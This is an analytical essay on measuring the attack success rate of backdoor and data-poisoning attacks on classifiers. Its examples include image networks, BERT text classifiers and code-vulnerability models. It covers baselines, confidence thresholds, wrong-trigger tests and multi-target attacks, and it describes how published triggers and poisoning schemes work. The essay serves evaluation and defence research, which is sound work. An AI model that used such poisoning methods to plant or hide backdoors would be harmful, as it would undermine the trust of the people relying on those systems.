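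The documentation of BackdoorMBTI, a toolkit for images, text, audio and video, gives two conflicting descriptions of an option called "pop". In *Adding New Attacks*, the option removes the target class from the dataset, and the example has it switched on. In *Poison Dataset Wrapper*, it removes every class except the target, and is off by default. The second description is probably a mistake. If it were accurate, switching the option on would leave only triggered deer in the test set, and the "ASR" would be the quantity $r$, which is close to 100% for any decent network.

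Users of a toolkit can check whether it excludes images from the target class by counting the images in the triggered test set. For CIFAR-10 with one target label, there should be 9,000.

### Counting only inputs the network got right

Some papers narrow the denominator further. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, count an input only if its true label is not the target and the backdoored network classifies it correctly without the trigger:

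$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq t,\ f(x_i) = y_i,\ f(T(x_i)) = t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq t,\ f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

They do this to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor. In the later exercise of the SecML-Torch tutorial, for example, the first network labelled 8 of the 85 untriggered zeros as 1. Adding a patch with no effect to all 85 would have given a usual ASR of 9.4%, but a filtered rate of 0%, because the filter would have excluded those 8.

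The filter has little effect on the ASR of an accurate network. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 8,424 of the 9,000 images that aren't deer, or 93.6%, and labels 4,500 of the 9,000 as deer once they carry the trigger. The ASR without the filter is 50%. If the network labeled all 576 images it originally got wrong as deer once they carried the trigger, the filtered rate would be 3,924/8,424, or 46.6%. If it labeled none of them as deer, the rate would be 4,500/8,424, or 53.4%. In general, the filter can't change the ASR by more than the network's error rate on non-target inputs.

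That limit is loose for a network with low clean accuracy. In the tutorial's first experiment, the network classified 633 of the 1,000 clean digits correctly. If those included all 126 ones, it was right about 507 of the other 874 digits and wrong about 367. The patch made the network classify 304 of those 874 digits as ones. The filtered ASR would be 0% if all 304 were among the 367 it had misclassified, and 60% if all were among the 507 it had classified correctly.

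Under Corallo and colleagues' formula, a trigger with no effect must score exactly zero, since every counted input was correct before and stays correct. One set of their results is hard to square with this. In two of their tasks, a model sees a handwritten digit, receives a separate integer from 0 to 9, and must give the sum or the product. They compared an ordinary neural network with DeepProbLog, a system in which the network only reads the digit and a logic program does the arithmetic. One of the attacks, FTrojan, hides its trigger in the frequency components of the image, and they report that it failed to plant a working backdoor in either task. These are its ASRs, next to the number of digit-and-integer pairs, out of 100, for which the target is already the correct answer:

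| Task | Target | Pairs with the target as correct answer | ASR, neural network | ASR, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Addition | 9 | 10 | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Addition | 13 | 6 | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 19 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Multiplication | 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 4 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
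| Multiplication | 81 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the pairs are about equally common in the test set, all eight rates match $p$, the target's share of that set. The conversion formula gives the same value for an ineffective trigger when the count includes target-class inputs.

Alternatively, the trigger may have scrambled the digits, so that the models read them at random. That would explain most of the rows but not the 19% for a product of zero. If an input's correct product isn't zero, its integer isn't zero either, so a random reading gives a product of zero only when the model reads the digit as 0, about one time in ten.

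The most likely explanation is that the evaluation behind these figures included target-class inputs, even though the published formula excludes them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Corallo and colleagues don't mention it. Their main finding, that DeepProbLog resists many of the attacks, doesn't depend on it. With the other three attacks, the ordinary network's ASRs on these tasks were almost all 80% or higher, far above what counting target-class inputs alone could produce.

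Whether target-class inputs are counted does, however, affect how to read DeepProbLog's low scores. When the target sum is 9, a backdoor can make the network misread the digit but can't change the integer. If the trigger makes the network read every digit as 4, only inputs with the integer 5 come out as 9, so the ASR can't exceed about 10%. The corner-patch attack from *BadNets* scored 9.8%. Under the published formula, that means the backdoor worked nearly as well as it could. If target-class inputs were counted, 9.8% could equally mean that the trigger did nothing.

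Even when applied as written, the filter makes the test set depend on the network. Suppose a repair leaves the CIFAR-10 network correct on only half of the 9,000 images that aren't deer. When the trigger is added, the network labels as deer 10% of the images it got right without the trigger and 60% of those it got wrong. The ordinary ASR is 35%, but the filtered ASR is 10%. The filter makes the repair look better by excluding images the repaired network gets wrong, even though an attacker could use them too.

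Counting only the images that a network classifies correctly without the trigger does not prove that a backdoor caused the changed predictions, since a patch may cover the part of an image that the network needs to classify it. The unfiltered rate over non-target inputs is the better default because its denominator is the same for every network. A paper that filters can keep the comparison fair by using only images that all the compared networks classify correctly.

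### Requiring the network to be confident

Chen and colleagues add a condition on the classifier's confidence. They accept a prediction only if the classifier gives the predicted label a probability higher than 0.85, and otherwise record the answer as "not sure". As they word it, the rule applies to clean accuracy as well as to ASR.

Counting images that miss the threshold as failures changes the numerator but not the denominator, so it can lower the ASR but not raise it. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network labels 8,100 of the 9,000 triggered images as deer, but with a probability of 0.85 or less for 900 of them. The ASR is 90% without the threshold and 80% with it. If a paper instead dropped every image that missed the threshold, and 300 of the images given other labels also missed it, the ASR would be 7,200/7,800, or 92.3%. A paper that mentions a threshold therefore has to state how it treated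 the images that missed it.

The argument for applying a threshold is that real systems use one. A face-recognition lock should stay shut when the probability of its best match is too low, so an attacker identified as the chief executive with a probability of 0.6 doesn't get in. For such a system, the success rate with the threshold matters more than the rate without it. The threshold made no difference to Chen and colleagues' attack keyed to a single photograph, because the probabilities were almost 1. It could matter more for faintly blended patterns, but Chen and colleagues don't report the success rates for those patterns without the threshold.

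One drawback of a probability threshold is that a network's probabilities can easily be changed without changing any of the labels it chooses. The network computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, halving the raw scores turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.75. If every triggered input had reached the target label with a probability of 0.90, this change would cut the ASR from 100% to 0% at a threshold of 0.85, even though the network still chose the target label every time. A defence could therefore appear to work just by making the network less confident. For a classifier that acts on its top answer whatever the probability, the ASR should be measured without a threshold, and a paper that uses a threshold should report both rates.

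Chen and colleagues dropped the confidence threshold when they tested the wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses. The attacker wants a success rate of zero in that test, and counting low-confidence answers makes zero harder to reach. Keeping the threshold for the correct trigger and dropping it for the wrong one both make the test harder for the attack.

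## What the rate would be without a backdoor, or with the wrong trigger

An ASR of 10% can come from a backdoor that works on one input in ten, or from a network with no backdoor that mistakes one input in ten for the target. Leaving target-class inputs out of the count doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a clean model also makes mistakes on the other classes. A researcher can measure those mistakes by running a clean model on the same triggered test inputs and finding the share that get the target label:

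$$b = \Pr\left[f_{\text{clean}}(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

This is the baseline rate. For an attack on a single source class, the condition after the bar becomes that $y$ is that class.

Dey and Islam give the baseline for two label-changing attacks on CIFAR-10, one meant to make a model label trucks as deer and the other to make it label dogs as cats. The clean model labelled 1 of the 1,000 triggered trucks as a deer and 61 of the 1,000 triggered dogs as cats, so the baselines are 0.1% and 6.1%.

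Suppose a defence brings both attacks down to an ASR of 10%, or 100 images out of 1,000. For trucks, that is 99 more than the clean model's count, so the backdoor accounts for almost the whole rate. For dogs, it is only 39 more, so the backdoor is much weaker even though the ASR is the same.

### Ordinary confusion and damage from the trigger

Some of the baseline is ordinary error, since dogs and cats look alike and a classifier will confuse some of them whether or not the attacker has altered the image. The rest comes from the trigger's effect on the image. A patch can hide the part that the network needs, and a sticker on a traffic sign can lower even a clean model's accuracy. Running the clean model on the same images without the trigger separates these two sources. If it labelled 5% of the dogs as cats without the trigger and 6.1% with it, the trigger would account for 1.1 percentage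 points of the baseline.

The ASR of a model without a backdoor seems to depend on the trigger in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). The paper's classifier decides whether a program contains a vulnerability. The attacker wants vulnerable programs to pass as safe, and only those programs count towards the ASR. The triggers are small edits that don't change what the program does, such as adding a condition that is never true or renaming a function. The clean model classified 50.8% of the vulnerable programs as safe with one trigger and 63.4% with another. The test programs were the same, so the model's ordinary errors on them can't explain the difference, although some of it may be variation between training runs.

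These baselines are high mainly because the task is hard, and the clean model was only 63.1% accurate. On a second task, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the clean model did much better and the baseline was about 8% for all five triggers.

Triggers that rewrite a whole text can have even higher baselines. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on text classifiers in which the trigger is a writing style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. Clean models gave the target label to between 79% and 91% of the restyled texts. On a hate-speech dataset, poisoning the training data of BERT, a widely used language model, raised the rate for poetry only from 88.6% to 90.0%. The attack would look strong if the 90.0% were reported without the clean model's rate.

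Subtracting the baseline can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On a collection of news articles, the Bible style reached an ASR of 97.6% with BERT, while a trigger based on sentence structure reached 94.1%. The baselines were 83.3% and 6.0%, so poisoning added 14 points for the Bible style and 88 for the sentence-structure trigger.

Shen and colleagues suggest two causes for the high baselines. Some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the training data, including 21.1% of the poetry-style test set they made from film reviews. In others, the rewriting changes the meaning, so the target label becomes the correct answer. Neither cause obviously explains the news results, since rewriting an article as scripture should seldom move it to one particular topic. A baseline above 80% is a good reason to check the rewritten texts before drawing conclusions about the backdoor. Texts whose correct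 label has changed to the target don't belong in the test set, because labeling them correctly counts as a success for the attacker.

### Subtracting and rescaling

Shen and colleagues correct for the baseline by subtraction. Their "attack success rate difference" is the poisoned model's ASR minus the clean model's, on the same triggered test set. The alternative is to divide that difference by the largest value it could have:

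$$s = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

The rescaled rate follows from a simple model. Suppose the backdoor works on a share $s$ of triggered inputs, and the network treats the remaining $1-s$ as a clean model would, misclassifying a share $b$ of them as the target class. Then $\mathrm{ASR} = s + (1-s)b$, and solving for $s$ gives that rate.

For an ASR of 10% on dogs, subtraction gives 3.9 points and rescaling gives 4.2%. For trucks, both give 9.9. The two corrections differ much more when the baseline is high, as in these results for the vulnerability classifier in Lee and colleagues. The attacker had poisoned 0.1% of the training set, about 21 programs picked at random:

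| Trigger | Baseline | ASR | ASR minus baseline | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that is never true | 56.7% | 60.6% | 3.9 points | 9.0% |
| Inactive statement that varies between programs | 55.8% | 58.3% | 2.4 points | 5.5% |
| Assertion that is always true | 50.8% | 57.4% | 6.6 points | 13.4% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 25.8 points | 70.4% |
| Number replaced by an equivalent expression | 58.1% | 53.8% | −4.3 points | −10.3% |

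The renamed function best shows the difference between subtraction and rescaling. Without the backdoor, only 36.6% of the triggered programs would not have produced the attacker's target output, and the backdoor raised the success rate by 25.8 points. Subtraction makes the attack look modest because even a perfect one would have scored only 36.6. Rescaling gives a perfect attack 100% whatever the baseline, which makes it easier to compare tasks.

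That advantage depends on rescaling's stronger assumption that the backdoor is equally likely to work on an input whether or not a clean model would have got it wrong. Subtraction doesn't need this assumption if it is only used to measure how much the poison raised the rate. But a reader who takes the difference as the share of inputs on which the backdoor works is assuming that it never works on an input the clean model would have sent to the target anyway. At the other extreme, it might work on all of those inputs, which would make the share equal to the full ASR. For the dogs, the possible range is 3.9% to 10%. For the condition that is never true, it is 3.9% to 60.6%, so neither correction is much help in estimating how many programs the backdoor affects.

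Both corrections also assume that poisoning leaves the network's ordinary mistakes unchanged. This is doubtful for the label-changing attack on dogs, which by Dey and Islam's counts relabelled at least 1,415 of the 5,000 training dogs as cats. That could easily teach a network to mistake dogs for cats even without the trigger, and the corrected rate would then include mistakes the trigger didn't cause. A researcher can check by running the poisoned network on dog images without the trigger and comparing its mistakes with the clean model's.

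In the same experiments, correcting for the baseline makes a defence look more effective. Dey and Islam deleted 2,728 training images with suspicious labels and retrained the network, which cut the ASR on dogs from 94.7% to 24.3%. They describe this as leaving about a quarter of the attack. Subtracting the baseline changes the rates to 88.6 and 18.2 points, which leaves about a fifth. Rescaling gives the same fraction because it divides both differences by the same number. On trucks, the corresponding defence left an ASR of 0.2%, 0.1 points above the baseline.

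Correcting for the baseline also makes it easier to compare attacks. Lee and colleagues' method for choosing which programs to poison raised the ASR from 60.6% to 70.7% with the never-true condition. This more than tripled the margin over the baseline, from 3.9 points to 14.0, though the gain in ASR alone seems moderate.

The last row of the table is negative because the poisoned models did worse for the attacker than the clean model, which is probably noise. It is better to keep the sign. Shen and colleagues define their difference as an absolute value, which would turn −4.3 into 4.3 and make a failed attack look like a weak success.

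Small positive differences also need care. Lee and colleagues mark an attack as showing no clear evidence of a backdoor if its average ASR is no higher than the baseline plus one standard deviation of the baseline. This test ignores the variation in the attack's own results. The inactive statement in the second row passes the test by 2.4 points, but this is weak evidence of a backdoor because its ASR had a standard deviation of 9.5 points over five runs.

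### Testing the wrong trigger

Testing a clean model shows what the trigger does without a backdoor. A researcher can also test the backdoored network with a different trigger to see whether it responds only to the pattern the attacker chose. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network labels 95% of images with a white square as deer. If it also labels 90% of images with a black square as deer, it has learned to respond to squares in general.

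Attackers have reason to want only the right trigger to work. If any pair of glasses opened a face-recognition lock, people who wear glasses would set off the backdoor by accident, and somebody would soon notice. Strangers could also use the backdoor without knowing the intended trigger.

Chen and colleagues therefore measured an "attack success rate with a wrong key", where the key is the trigger. They added a different trigger to images of other people and found the share that the network classified as the target person. They used another photograph as the wrong key for the attack keyed to one photograph, and other sunglasses and reading glasses for the attacks with glasses. The rate was 0% for every kind of attack they tried, including those with real glasses and those on a network that had already been trained on a large set of clean faces.

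Ordinary errors would rarely push this rate far above zero, because the network chose among 1,283 people and could mistake a face for any of them. The result for the glasses is still informative, because every poisoned face in those attacks wore them. The network could have learned to label anyone in glasses as the target person, and it evidently didn't. A zero is stronger evidence when the wrong glasses have nearly the same frame as the trigger than when they differ in shape and colour.

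Text triggers made of several words can fail this test badly. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, studied a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews whose trigger was a sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They inserted the full sentence, and then shorter versions of it, into test reviews:

| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
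|---|---|---|
| Full trigger sentence | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

The first two fragments worked almost as well as the whole trigger, and a reviewer might easily write either one. The clean model's rates were all close to 6%, so the words alone did little to change a review's apparent sentiment. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model, so an ordinary validation test would not have revealed the problem.

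Yang and colleagues call the success rate of a fragment its "false triggered rate", and they also leave target-class inputs out of it. They measure it by inserting the fragment into every non-target review. Using only test reviews that already contain the fragment might leave very few, and each fragment would be tested on a different set. For the trigger as a whole, they average the rates of five plausible fragments.

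That average was 63.9% for the film reviews and between 55% and 99% on four other datasets. It depends on which fragments the researcher picks. The three in the table average 75.6%, nearly 12 points more than the published average for five. The average is not the chance that a random review will set off the backdoor, which also depends on how often the fragments appear. If one review in 10,000 contained the first fragment, and 94.4% of those set off the backdoor, there would be roughly one accidental activation per 10,600 reviews.

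Training can lower the false triggered rate. Yang and colleagues built another attack that required three trigger words together. Its training data included correctly labelled texts containing only two of the three words, so the network learned to ignore incomplete triggers. The average false triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10% across the five datasets, while the ASR stayed above 95%. For film reviews, the false triggered rate was 8.4%, not far above the clean model's rate of about 6% for fragments of the trigger sentence. Like the ASR, the false triggered rate has to be compared with a baseline, because a clean model also misclassifies some texts.

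### What a low rate leaves open

An ASR close to the baseline means that the trigger adds little on average over the tested inputs. The network may still have a backdoor, because the average can stay near the baseline even if the trigger always works on a few inputs. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one that works, while the defender needs evidence from many. Riaz and Yu (2026) describe this asymmetry in *Low-ASR Backdoors*.

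Suppose a backdoor in the CIFAR-10 network works only on photographs of red trucks, and 45 of the 9,000 test images other than deer show one. If it works on all 45, it adds at most half a percentage point to the ASR, which would be hard to distinguish from variation in the baseline. But an attacker with a picture of a red truck would succeed every time. Chen and colleagues built a real attack of this kind, keyed to a single photograph. It succeeded every time on that photograph and on slightly noisy copies of it, but the rate was 0% when they used another photograph as the key.

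A single success is weak evidence of a backdoor, since the clean model also mistook 61 triggered dogs for cats. An input would point to a backdoor if the suspect network reliably classified it as the target class and clean models trained the same way did not.

The ASR also describes only the trigger used in the test. A defender usually doesn't know the attacker's trigger and has to guess. In the experiments with glasses, the ASR was often above 90% with the right pair, but a defender who tried the wrong pair on the same network would have measured 0%.

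## Scoring attacks whose target depends on the true class

The "deer" backdoor gives every triggered image the same label. An attacker can also let the label depend on what the image really shows, so that a triggered cat becomes a deer and a triggered deer becomes a dog. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, cover both cases with a target function $\phi$, which takes an input's true label and returns the label the attacker wants. If $S$ is the set of classes the attacker wants to change, then

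$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in S \text{ and } f(T(x_i)) = \phi(y_i)]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in S]}$$

The usual attacks differ only in $\phi$ and $S$, except that a random-target attack has no single wanted label:

| Attack | Wanted label | Inputs to count |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | $t$ for every class | All except class $t$ |
| All-to-all | $(y+1) \bmod K$, the next of $K$ classes | All |
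| One-to-one | $t$ for class $s$ | Class $s$ only |
| Several source classes | $t$ for the chosen classes | The chosen classes |
| Random-target | Anything except $y$ | All |

Popovic and colleagues' own formula has no set $S$ and divides by the number of test inputs. They keep inputs that already belong to the target class so that the denominator stays the same for every class.

For a one-to-one attack, leaving out $S$ can greatly inflate the attack success rate. Suppose the attacker wants triggered trucks to become deer and everything else to keep its label. A researcher might set $\phi(y) = y$ for the other nine classes and count the whole CIFAR-10 test set. A clean network with 93.65% accuracy would then score about 84% even if the trigger had no effect, because every correctly classified image from those nine classes would count as a success.

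### All-to-all attacks

Gu and colleagues built an all-to-all backdoor for the MNIST digits. Their network had to read each triggered digit as the next one up (9 presumably became 0). The clean model's average error was 0.50%. The backdoored model's was 0.48% on clean images and 0.56% on triggered ones. Subtracting the error rates from 100% gives these results for each digit:

| Digit | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | ASR |
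|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 99.69% |
| 1 | 99.82% | 99.74% | 99.82% |
| 2 | 99.71% | 99.71% | 99.22% |
| 3 | 99.50% | 99.60% | 99.50% |
| 4 | 99.80% | 99.60% | 99.39% |
| 5 | 99.55% | 99.50% | 99.33% |
| 6 | 99.16% | 99.27% | 99.27% |
| 7 | 99.42% | 99.61% | 99.71% |
| 8 | 99.28% | 99.28% | 99.39% |
| 9 | 98.81% | 99.01% | 99.01% |
| Average | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |

Gu and colleagues measured the error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, as in their other digit attacks, and reported 0.56%. Measured against the true labels, the error would be at least 99.44%. A reader who assumed the reported figure used the true labels would think the trigger had almost no effect.

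In an all-to-all attack, every digit has a wrong label as its target, so the success rate can include all classes without a decision about whether to count target-class inputs.

### The accuracy ceiling

All-to-all attacks usually have lower ASRs than all-to-one attacks with the same trigger. When Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a corner patch and a pattern blended into the whole image both reached an ASR of 100% with one target. In all-to-all attacks, the patch reached 93.37% and the blended pattern 90.12%. The warping attack in *WaNet* (2021) averaged 99.40% over eight CIFAR-10 models with one target, and 93.36% in an all-to-all attack.

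A network can label every image with a white square "deer" just by detecting the square. An attack that turns cats into deer and deer into dogs also requires the network to recognise the animal. If it mistakes a cat for a dog and then moves one class along, it outputs "frog" and the attack fails. The MNIST results fit this explanation, since digits that the backdoored network often misread without the trigger also tended to have more errors with it. The correlation across the ten digits is 0.74, although each of these error rates comes from ten images or fewer.

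The ASR is therefore limited, approximately, by how accurately the network can recognise the true class when the trigger is present. Let $a$ be that accuracy, and suppose the network applies the shift to a share $s$ of triggered inputs, whether or not it has read them correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx s\,a, \qquad s \approx \frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{a}$$

Nobody can observe $a$ directly, because the network outputs only the shifted label. Clean accuracy is the obvious substitute, so ASR divided by clean accuracy roughly estimates how often the shift works.

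Clean accuracy limits all-to-all ASR most on hard datasets. The clean PreAct-ResNet18 in *BackdoorBench* has an accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-100, so an all-to-all ASR near 71% would be close to the ceiling, while an all-to-one attack on the same network could approach 100%. An all-to-all ASR of 68% on CIFAR-100 would be 96% of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy is 93.65%, an all-to-all ASR of 86% would be 92% of clean accuracy, so the CIFAR-100 attack would have done better relative to what was possible, despite its lower ASR.

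The ratio also changes the order of published results:

| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy | All-to-all ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | MNIST | 99.52% | 99.44% | 99.9% |
| *WaNet* | MNIST | 99.44% | 95.90% | 96.4% |
| *WaNet* | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 93.36% | 98.9% |
| *WaNet* | GTSRB | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.9% |
| *WaNet* | CelebA | 78.73% | 78.58% | 99.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, patch | CIFAR-10 | 94.29% | 93.37% | 99.0% |
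| Liu and colleagues, blended | CIFAR-10 | 93.75% | 90.12% | 96.1% |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, which *WaNet* sorts into eight classes according to whether the person is smiling, has an open mouth and wears heavy makeup. Of the four *WaNet* results, the one on CelebA has the lowest ASR but the highest ratio of ASR to clean accuracy. On MNIST, the warping attack reached a much higher ASR of 95.90%, but this was 3.5 points below clean accuracy.

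The ASR can exceed clean accuracy. In the MNIST table, the backdoored network made fewer errors on triggered 1s, 7s and 8s than on clean ones. The difference is only one image per digit, but larger differences are possible. The network also trains on triggered images and may distinguish some of them more easily than clean ones. It can also mistake one digit for another and still output the attacker's label by chance.

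A trigger can also carry the target label itself. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate, barely visible change for each image, using a second network to push the image's features towards the target label. The attacker has already worked out that a cat should be classified as a deer, so the victim network doesn't need to recognise the cat. Such a change might also fool a network without a backdoor, which makes the baseline rate (the clean model's rate on the same images) especially important.

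The ceiling can also be lower than clean accuracy, because a trigger may hide part of the image. This probably explains some of the gap between Liu and colleagues' two triggers, since a pattern spread over the whole photograph hides more of the object than a patch in the corner. When all triggered images share one target class, the lost detail doesn't matter, and both triggers reached a 100% attack success rate.

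For the same reason, a defence can lower an all-to-all ASR without weakening the backdoor. If a repair cut a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 94% to 50%, the all-to-all ASR would probably fall to about 50% even if the network still shifted its prediction on every triggered image. The ratio of ASR to clean accuracy would stay near 100%, showing that the backdoor still worked. An all-to-one ASR might hardly change after the same repair.

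### Attacks on chosen source classes

Some attackers want the trigger to work on only one class, or a few. *L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, defines the ASR for this case as the fraction of triggered test images from the source class or classes that the network assigns to the target. A perfect truck-to-deer attack then scores 100%. If a researcher counted all 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that aren't deer, the same attack would score 11.1%, and an attack that also turned cats and ships into deer would wrongly look better.

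Gu and colleagues' ninety single-pair attacks on MNIST follow the source-class rule. The least successful attack, which made the network classify triggered 1s as 5s, had an error of 0.09%. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones, more than any other digit, so this error is a single image and the smallest nonzero error possible for any digit. Gu and colleagues report that the other 89 attacks all had lower errors, so those attacks apparently never failed. Across the ninety networks, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean model's.

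These figures don't show whether the trigger worked only on the intended digit. A network trained to read triggered 1s as 5s could have learned to read any triggered digit as a 5, and its ASR on 1s would be just as high. Checking for this requires a second rate, the share of triggered inputs from the other classes that the network classifies as the target class.

*Demon in the Variant* (2019) gives both rates for a traffic-sign network. The attacker added mislabelled, triggered images of the source class, equal to 2% of the training data. Another 0.1% were "cover" images, triggered images from other classes that kept their correct labels. The network classified 97% of triggered source-class images as the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

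An average like 12.1% can hide large differences between classes. With 43 equally common kinds of sign, about the same average would result if the trigger diverted every image from five of the other 41 classes and none from the remaining 36. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) therefore measures the rate for each class separately, adding the trigger to 1,000 test images per class, and calls it the "class collateral damage rate". For many of its classifiers, the trigger diverted a significant share of images from at least one class that the attacker hadn't chosen. The paper attributes this to some classes' resemblance to the source class.

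*CASSOCK* (2022) calls the same idea the "false positive rate", and *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) calls it the "suspicion rate". The latter paper instead uses "false positive rate" for how often an object that merely resembles the trigger works on the source class. It considers the suspicion rate more important, because an innocent person who happens to wear the trigger and is misidentified could expose the attack.

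*T-Backdoor* (2026) shows why a source-class ASR needs this companion. It attacks networks that process recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. The triggers alter the timing of the recorded events, and the attacker chose three source classes from an event-camera version of CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, source classes | ASR | False trigger rate, other classes | Difference |
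|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 49.67% | 83.67% | 28.00% | 55.67 points |
| Rate | 54.00% | 79.00% | 41.33% | 37.67 points |
| Jitter | 51.67% | 80.67% | 26.83% | 53.84 points |

The three triggers have ASRs within five points of each other. They differ much more in the gap between their rates on source and other classes, and the "rate" trigger is by far the least selective. A trigger with the same rate on source and other classes would be an ordinary all-to-one backdoor, regardless of what the attacker intended.

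The ASRs are also far above the networks' clean accuracy on the source classes. The all-to-all ceiling doesn't apply here, because a network can confuse the three source classes with each other and still send all three to the target. It only has to separate them from the other classes, and the false trigger rates show that it often failed to.

### Random-target attacks

In a random-target attack, the attacker only wants the network to be wrong. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network on signs with a yellow square sticker, giving each one a randomly chosen incorrect label. Its accuracy, measured against the true labels, was:

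| Class | Clean model, no sticker | Clean model, sticker | Backdoored model, no sticker | Backdoored model, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 87.8% | 81.3% | 87.8% | 0.8% |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 72.6% | 83.2% | 0.8% |
| Warning signs | 91.0% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 1.9% |
| Reported average | 90.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 1.3% |

(The first figure for stop signs is probably a misprint. The same clean model scores 89.7% elsewhere in the paper, which fits the average of 90.0% better.)

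Any error counts as a success, so the ASR is 100% minus the accuracy on triggered signs, or 98.7%. By the same rule, the clean model's ASR is 18.0%. It makes ten points of those errors without the sticker, and the sticker adds the other eight, causing the most errors on speed-limit signs. Poisoning therefore raised the ASR by 80.7 points, which is 98.4% of the largest possible increase.

Comparison with a clean model matters more for untargeted attacks than for any other label rule. *CUBA* (2025) defines their ASR as the share of triggered inputs whose predicted label differs from the true one. On CIFAR-100, a clean network with 71% accuracy would score 29% even if the trigger did nothing. In an all-to-all attack, the same network would score about 0.3% if its errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, because only one wrong label counts as a success.

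Counting every error also hides whether the errors vary. An all-to-one backdoor turns nearly every non-target image into an error, so on CIFAR-10 it would score about 90% as an untargeted attack. *CUBA* adds a "dispersibility score" to measure how evenly the successful attacks are spread over a set of $H$ target classes:

$$\mathrm{DS} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{H}\right)^2}$$

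Here $p_j$ is the share of successful attacks that end in class $j$. A perfectly even spread scores 1. The lowest score, when every successful attack ends in the same class, is $1 - \sqrt{H-1}/H$. That is 0.70 for ten classes and 0.90 for a hundred, so a score of 0.90 can mean a fairly even spread on CIFAR-10 or no spread on CIFAR-100.

The highest ASR one should expect depends on how the attacker draws the random labels. Gu and colleagues drew only incorrect labels. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), which uses a backdoor to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use, draws from all $K$ labels with equal probability, so one poisoned image in $K$ keeps its true label. A network that followed this rule exactly, by answering at random, would be right on 10% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and have an ASR of 90%. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, its ASR would be 100%. Real networks output their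 top-scoring label instead of drawing at random, so 90% is a reference point that their ASR can exceed.

### Several targets

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks between all-to-one and all-to-all. The attacker sorts the classes into $X$ groups and gives each group its own target. A single trigger sends inputs from every group to that group's target.

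Wang and colleagues define the ASR as the proportion of poisoned samples "misclassified into the target classes". Taken literally, this would count images labelled with another class's target. Suppose that in an all-to-all attack the target for cats is "deer", and the network labels 1,000 triggered cats as 860 deer, 80 frogs, 20 other animals and vehicles, and 40 cats. Counting only the deer labels gives an ASR of 86%. The literal definition gives 96%, because every class is a target and all 960 misclassified images therefore count. Wang and colleagues probably scored each image against the target for its own true class, because they define the attack by a function from true class to target, as Popovic and colleagues do.

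They attacked ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a white square and 5% poisoned data, and then tried six defences. Two of these were Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can trigger, and fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images hardly use. These are the averages over five runs without a defence and with each of those two.

| Number of targets | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
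|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

Most of the fall in the undefended ASR happens between one target and two, and the accuracy ceiling explains only part of that fall. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives the clean model's accuracy as 91.7%, so the ratio for ten targets is 94.5%. With two targets, the ceiling should be higher than 91.7%, because confusing two classes in the same group still leads to the right target. If each group had five classes and errors were spread evenly, four-ninths of the errors would stay within the group and the ceiling would be 95.4%. The measured 89.2% is about six points lower, so the network must also have had trouble learning the shift.

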